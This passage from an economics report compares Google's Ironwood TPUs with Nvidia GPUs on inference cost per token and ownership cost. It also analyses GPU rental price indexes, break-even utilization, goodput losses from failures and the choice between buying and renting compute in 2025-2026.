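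The 30% utilization assumed for GB300 may be too low. An H100 at $1.42 an hour, with a peak of about 2 petaFLOP/s and the 39.5% utilization that Patel and Nishball measured, costs about $1.80 per effective petaFLOP-hour, which would make a GB300 at 30% no cheaper for training. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the H100 figure comes from a small benchmark and the 30% is a rule of thumb for real workloads. But if both Ironwood and GB300 reach 40%, the saving is again 36%.

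The estimate also depends on the GB300's hourly cost, which SemiAnalysis had lowered to between $2.31 and $2.36 by mid-2026. At $2.31 and equal MFU, renting Ironwood at $1.60 saves about 25% per unit of work. Google (2026) published MLPerf Training results for Ironwood in November, so buyers no longer have to rely entirely on assumed MFUs. They can multiply a benchmark run's chip-hours by the hourly cost to get the cost of training.

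### Measured inference on TPUs

In an early independent test in November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's previous TPU generation, v6e, delivered about a fifth of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the software was only a couple of months old and that large customers pay far less than the list price of $2.70 an hour. The TPU would have had to cost about $0.54 an hour to match Nvidia, so price alone can't explain the result, and their objection depends mostly on better software.

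That software had improved considerably by September 2026, when Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first outside measurements of Ironwood in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, which are Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs in ordinary servers. Every chip used 8-bit numbers (FP8), with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The same chips processed the prompts and generated the answers (aggregated serving), one token at a time and without speculative decoding.

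| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Ironwood's advantage in tokens per dollar, at 20 per user | – | 50.4% | 96.0% |

The 50% and 96% advantages apply only at that slow, high-volume setting, where users also waited longer for a response to begin on Ironwood (5.41 seconds) than on B200 (3.75) or B300 (2.40). At 100 tokens per second, Ironwood did less work per chip than either GPU, and its advantage came from its lower costs, which were 19% below B200's and 34% below B300's. B200 was cheaper in a small part of the range, around a median response time of 30 seconds.

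Nvidia led when its chips could use features that Ironwood lacked. Ironwood has no hardware for calculating with 4-bit numbers (FP4), which is faster but can reduce the quality of answers. In September, its public software also lacked a fully optimised version of disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips reads prompts and another writes answers. A GB300 rack using disaggregated serving did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even with Ironwood priced at Google's own cost.

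The choice of model also affects the comparison. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for Qwen3.5 and other models. Ironwood multiplies matrices in blocks of 256 by 256, and models with smaller internal dimensions leave part of each block idle. Llama 3 8B, for example, can use at most half of that capacity in its attention calculations. Ibarra and colleagues expected some models to need entirely new low-level code before they ran competitively on TPUs.

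### What Ironwood costs different users

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes a chip's cost to its designer from its cost to outside customers, who also pay the designer's margin. Google's internal cost for Ironwood, $1.03 per chip-hour, is the right figure for estimating what Google spends to run Gemini, but a company choosing between TPUs and GPUs needs the external cost.

The external cost isn't public, but the published ratios reveal it. At Google's internal cost, Ironwood's advantages in the 20-token test rise from 50.4% to 76.7% over B200, and from 96.0% to 130.2% over B300. The chips did the same work in both cases, so only the hourly cost can explain the change:

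- TPU buyer: $1.03 × 1.767 / 1.504 = $1.21
- B200: $1.03 × 1.767 × 8,903 / 9,364 = $1.73
- B300: $1.03 × 2.302 × 8,925 / 9,364 = $2.26

The two GPU figures match the ownership costs in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* and its companion page for the B300. The $1.21 is also plausible, because Anthropic paid $10 billion for finished racks with 400,000 chips. That is $25,000 per chip, or about $0.75 an hour over five years at a 10% cost of capital. The remaining $0.46 for space, power and everything else is close to the $0.44 for space and electricity in the H100 example.

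| Chip | Cost per chip-hour | Who pays it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | $1.03 | Google | Published, 2026 |
| Ironwood | About $1.21 | A large AI lab that buys TPUs | Derived, 2026 |
| Ironwood | $1.60 | Anthropic, renting | Published estimate, 2025 |
| H100 | $1.17 | Hyperscaler that owns it | Published, 2026 |
| B200 | $1.73 | Hyperscaler that owns it | Published, 2026 |
| GB200 NVL72 | $1.84–$1.86 | Hyperscaler that owns it | Published, 2026 |
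| B300 | $2.26 | Hyperscaler that owns it | Published, 2026 |
| GB300 NVL72 | $2.31–$2.36 | Hyperscaler that owns it | Published, 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $3.57 | Operator that owns it | Published, 2026 |

Which chip is cheaper per token can depend on which of Ironwood's three costs is used. At 100 tokens per second per user, a lab that rents Ironwood at $1.60 an hour pays about $0.24 per million tokens, more than the $0.222 for an owned B200. A lab that rents B200s would also pay the cloud company's margin, so a fair comparison uses either rental prices or ownership costs for both chips.

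### Nvidia's response

Nvidia responded to the 2025 publicity about TPUs by saying publicly that it remained well ahead, and to the later TPU results by submitting new benchmark results. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported TPU results on AgentX in November 2026. By then, disaggregated serving worked on Ironwood. On Qwen3.5, Ironwood beat a GB300 rack at every speed when both used 8-bit numbers, and roughly matched it when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers.

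Nvidia's first 4-bit attempt still cost 1.64 times as much per token as Ironwood for external customers across most of the range. If that comparison uses the buyer's $1.21, the ratio would fall to about 1.24 for a lab renting Ironwood at $1.60. Shan and colleagues reported that Nvidia had assigned engineers to work nights and weekends on a better 4-bit result, and thought Nvidia could eventually regain a slight lead with 4-bit numbers.

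Nvidia already had that lead on another model, GLM-5.2, though with some loss of accuracy. Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X when all of them ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers. On Kimi K3, a larger model, Ironwood was only competitive with a GB300 rack.

Nvidia can also point to the range of work its chips handle. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) notes that only Nvidia's platform had results on every training benchmark in the November round. A buyer with one large, stable workload can tune its software for a cheaper chip, as Anthropic does with TPUs. But a buyer who runs many different models could spend more on the engineering each one needs to run on TPUs than it saves on hardware.

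## Comparing ownership cost with rental prices

The cost of owning a GPU doesn't determine the price of renting one. The estimated cost of owning an H100 fell by only about 10 cents an hour between 2023 and 2025, to $1.42. Over the same period, the price of a one-year rental contract fell from about $3 an hour to $1.70, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. An owner's profit and the choice between buying and renting both depend on the gap between the rental price and the cost of ownership.

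### What a quoted price means

Two quotes for the same chip in the same week can differ by a factor of two, mostly because the customers are buying different things.

| Price | What the customer gets | Use beside TCO |
|---|---|---|
| List | The published rate, before discounts | Poor guide |
| On-demand | GPUs by the hour, with no commitment | Only after allowing for idle hours |
| Spot | Spare GPUs that the provider can take back | Only after allowing for idle hours |
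| One-year contract | Reserved GPUs for a year | Shows one year's profit |
| Four- or five-year contract | Reserved GPUs for most of their life | Closest match |
| Index | An average of some of the above | Depends on the mix |

TCO spreads the purchase price over several years, so the fairest comparison is with a rental contract of similar length. List prices are the least useful for this comparison. For example, Nanos and colleagues assume that a large customer pays 75% less than Amazon's on-demand list price for B200 servers.

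Most of the GPU rental market is in contracts of six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Buyers and sellers negotiate these privately. On-demand providers post a price and keep it unchanged for long periods, so a rise in demand first reduces the number of available GPUs.

### How two H100 indexes work

For its one-year contract index, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers each month. It publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles and checks it against transactions, including some it arranged itself. The headline figures match the midpoint of the range, which was $1.70 in October 2025, when the range was $1.45 to $1.95. The prices are for contracts in which the customer pays 25% in advance, so a contract without prepayment would normally cost more.

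SemiAnalysis' other index mixes several kinds of price. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and GPU marketplaces, weighted toward hyperscalers. For the H100, it also blends in the contract survey. The calculation excludes implausible jumps and, if a provider's price is missing, reuses the last one for a limited time.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
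|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

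The composite index didn't reflect the recovery of early 2026. One-year contract prices rose 38% between October and March and on-demand H100s sold out, while the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. (A live reading from SemiAnalysis in March was $2.82.) The reason isn't clear, because SemiAnalysis doesn't publish the index's exact inputs and weights.

### Rents in late 2026

H100 rental prices kept rising into September, though unevenly. On the trading platform Ornn, the price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*). That 79-cent gap is larger than most of the year's price movements, so a series that switches from one measure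 to the other can't reliably track prices.

Blackwell rental prices rose much faster. In August 2025, low-priced neoclouds charged about $2.40 an hour for a B200. The composite index for the B200 was $3.68 in April 2026, and Ornn's price was $6.75 in September. By 28 November, the B200 cost $9.52 and the B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These figures come from different measures, so they are better evidence of the direction of prices than of the size of the rise.

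There were also signs that the rental market was weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some startups were quietly trying to rent out their servers. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 an hour to about $11. The indexes didn't yet show a general fall. In the week to 28 November, the B300 fell 5.7%, but the B200 rose 4.7%, and the H100 and H200 also rose.

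### Why rents move

In the short run, supply and demand set the rent, because new clusters take months to build. Over longer periods, running costs and competition from newer chips limit it. An owner will switch off a GPU if the rent doesn't cover its running costs, which are about $0.44 an hour for an H100's space and electricity. Customers won't pay more for an old chip than the same work would cost on a new one.

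The minimum rent is higher for new purchases because it must also cover the price of the hardware and a return on that investment. Nishball and colleagues estimated that a neocloud needs at least $4.92 an hour for a Vera Rubin GPU on a five-year contract. They put the maximum at $12.25, the price at which Rubin would cost as much per unit of peak computing speed as a GB300.

The falls in rental prices in 2024 and 2025 fit this account well. Neoclouds had plenty of GPUs and competed to keep them rented, and most people expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down further. In October 2025 the low end of the one-year range was $1.45, three cents above the cost of ownership. At that price it still made sense for owners to run the H100s they had, but they had little reason to buy more.

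Supply and demand also explain most of the 2026 rise. SemiAnalysis attributes the extra demand to AI agents, image and video generation, and wider use of open models. Supply tightened at the same time. Memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or dropped new clusters. AI labs renewed their H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

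The ceiling worked less well. In May 2026, a GB300 on a five-year contract rented for about $0.70 an hour per petaFLOP/s of peak speed. At that rate an H100, with about 2 petaFLOP/s, should have rented for no more than $1.40 an hour, yet one-year contracts cost over $2. Part of the gap comes from comparing contracts of different lengths. But a new chip that is cheaper per petaFLOP/s also limits the price of an old one only if customers can get it, and in early 2026 they mostly couldn't.

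The ceiling on H100 rents rose with Blackwell rents. If a B300 has the same peak speed as a GB300, the B300's November price of $10.85 implies an H100 ceiling of about $4.30, which is above the H100 prices of September and October.

The ceiling also depends on the workload. A GB200 does about 11 times as much work as an H100 on the large DeepSeek R1 model, so an H100 at half the price of a B200, which Ornn's customers paid in September, would have been poor value for running that model. Those customers probably had other uses for it, such as fine-tuning or running smaller models. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) argues that demand for open models extends the useful life of older GPUs. Ornn sells GPU price data, but the H100's recovery supports its argument.

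### What an owner earns

An owner who rents out GPUs breaks even when the rent from the busy hours covers the cost of all of them:

break-even utilization = hourly TCO / hourly rental price

If a GPU-hour costs $1.42 to own and rents for $2.82, the owner breaks even at about 50% utilization, meaning that customers pay for half of the available hours. Because TCO includes the cost of capital, an owner at break-even still earns the returns that lenders and shareholders require.

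That 50% applies to a single year at a single price. The table adds a higher cost of capital and the risk that rents fall, using the 18% yearly decline seen in A100 rents. It assumes a five-year life and that the $1.42 includes a 10% cost of capital.

| Case | TCO | Rent | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index, March 2026 | $1.42 | $2.82 | 50% |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $1.42 | $2.35 | 60% |
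| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.42 | $1.70 | 84% |
| $2.82 at first, falling 18% a year | $1.42 | $2.05 average | 69% |
| The same, with capital at 15% | $1.54 | $2.08 average | 74% |

The averages give more weight to early rents, because money received sooner is worth more, and a higher cost of capital strengthens that effect. A provider also can't rent out every GPU it owns. Nanos and colleagues report that experienced providers keep 2% to 6% of their servers as spares, which adds as much as nine cents to the cost of each H100-hour they can sell.

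Longer contracts remove most of the idle time but usually pay less. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares yearly revenue per megawatt from several companies' contracts. The last column converts this to revenue per GPU-hour using SemiAnalysis' figure of about 24,000 GB300s in 50 megawatts. The conversion is rough, since companies count megawatts differently and some contracts may cover other chips.

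| Contract | Length | Revenue per megawatt a year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, short contracts | 3–6 months | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| IREN with Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.45 |
| Nscale, average | 5 years or more | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

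Owning a GB300 costs a hyperscaler $2.31 to $2.36 an hour. CoreWeave's short contracts bring in about four times that, while IREN's contract with Microsoft roughly covers it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to build and earns $40 billion a year, but the revenue figure matched only the shortest contracts.

This pattern, in which GPUs cost more now than on long contracts, is what traders call backwardation. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* attributes it to current scarcity and an expectation of lower prices later. The pattern doesn't always hold: in April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported data from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data showing that some long contracts cost more than on-demand GPUs, because companies were paying extra to secure future supply.

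An owner may still prefer a long contract despite its lower rent, because the contract makes borrowing cheaper. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that 96% of CoreWeave's debt costs 7% because of customers with top credit ratings, while buyers of its ordinary bonds want 15% to 16%. Paying 15% instead of 7% adds about 19 cents an hour to the cost of an H100 over five years. That is small compared with the gap between rents on short and long contracts in 2026, but it would have taken most of the profit from a one-year contract in October 2025.

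### Who gained from the 2026 rise

For new GB300 clusters on five-year contracts, Nishball and colleagues estimate a return of 15.6% a year. Returns rise quickly with rent because the costs are mostly fixed. In their Vera Rubin example, raising the rent from about $4.90 to $8.00 an hour lifts the return from 15% to 38%.

According to SemiAnalysis, the neoclouds that gained most from rising rents had many H100s, contracts about to expire or new capacity about to open. A neocloud with five-year contracts earned nothing extra from its existing GPUs. Investors were still unconvinced, and shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their recent range while rents were rising in the spring.

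In May, Nishball and colleagues thought AI labs were gaining more than the neoclouds. They estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% within the year, because each GPU produced far more tokens, and they expected the labs' margins to keep growing. Memory makers had also raised prices sharply, while Nvidia and its chip manufacturer, TSMC, had barely raised theirs.

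By November that forecast looked doubtful. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that token prices had plunged during the year because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while GPU rents had risen. Customers were using more AI, but their spending was growing much more slowly than before. Cheaper tokens pass some of the labs' gains on to their customers and limit how much labs can pay for GPUs, which is a reason to doubt that owners will keep getting the rents of autumn 2026.

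### What a renter pays

A renter's costs also go beyond the price per GPU-hour. In April 2026, Nanos and colleagues proposed this formula:

monthly cost = GPU rent + storage + network + control plane + support + setup + debugging + goodput loss

The control plane consists of the ordinary servers and software that handle logins and schedule jobs. The cost of setup and debugging is mostly engineers' time. Goodput is the useful work a cluster completes, so goodput loss is the rent a customer pays for time lost to failures. Nanos and colleagues call the sum TCO, but it includes the cloud company's profit, so it isn't comparable with an owner's cost of $1.42.

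Failures are expensive in training because one broken GPU can stop thousands of others. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. If spare servers are ready, the loss is:

GPU-hours lost per failure = (time to notice + half the checkpoint interval + restart time) × GPUs in the job + repair time × GPUs out of service

Dividing this by the average number of GPU-hours between failures gives the share of the cluster's time that is lost.

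The main example is a cluster of 5,184 GB300s at $4 per GPU-hour, with 4,096 of them training one model. It compares a typical "gold"-tier neocloud in SemiAnalysis' provider rankings with a hyperscaler and a lower-ranked "silver" neocloud.

| Provider | Goodput loss | Total cost, relative to gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-tier neocloud | 6.14% | 1.00 |
| Hyperscaler | 10.53% | 1.10 |
| Silver-tier neocloud | 20.91% | 1.15 |

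Rent for this cluster is about $14.9 million a month, so each percentage point of lost goodput costs roughly $149,000. Lost goodput accounts for almost all of the silver tier's extra cost. The hyperscaler's extra cost comes mainly from paid support and a month of paid setup.

These results depend on assumptions about both the providers and their customers. The gold and hyperscaler clusters both lose 5.5% to downtime, so the difference in their goodput comes from software. The gold customer keeps 32 GPUs idle as spares, while the hyperscaler's customer uses a recovery method that slows training by 5%. The silver customer has no such software and restarts from checkpoints. If the gold customer did the same, with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, its loss would be about 11% instead of 6.14%.

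The silver figure is also hard to reproduce. Nanos and colleagues assume that a silver provider takes an hour to notice a failure, 15 minutes to restart the job and an hour to repair the server. At one failure per 15,000 GPU-hours, the rate in their other examples, the loss would be about 35% before counting work lost since the last checkpoint. The published loss of 20.91% matches a 45-minute stop. The default settings in SemiAnalysis's free calculator give different losses again, 13.52% for gold and 28.35% for silver.

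Reliability matters much less for small jobs. Goodput losses are between 0.23% and 0.96% on 2,048 B200s running 64-GPU research jobs. When inference runs on single eight-GPU servers, the other servers take over if one fails. The gold and silver tiers then differ by less than 1% in total cost if their GPU prices are equal. A company that runs models this way can safely choose the cheaper provider.

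A customer should treat published comparisons as a starting point and rerun the calculation with its own job sizes and each provider's failure records. That includes the comparison commissioned by Nebius, which is itself a gold-tier company.

### Choosing between buying and renting

1. Estimate how many hours a year the GPUs will be in use, and for how many years.
2. Calculate TCO with the buyer's own cost of capital and purchase price. A small company won't get a hyperscaler's $1.42.
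3. Get contract quotes for the same chip, including any prepayment. For on-demand GPUs, buying is cheaper if expected use exceeds TCO divided by the rental price, or 50% at $1.42 and $2.82. For reserved GPUs, compare the two prices directly, because the customer pays for idle hours either way.
4. Add storage, support, engineers' time and goodput loss to both sides, leaving out anything the TCO or the rent already covers. Owners have failures too, and they have to arrange their own repairs.
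5. Repeat the comparison with falling rents. A one-year contract at $2.35, renewed for five years at rents that fall 18% a year, averages about $1.70. A buyer whose TCO is $1.80 would lose money by buying, even though renting looks more expensive in the first year.
6. If the answer changes under plausible assumptions, buy only enough GPUs for the work that will run all the time, and rent the rest on short contracts.
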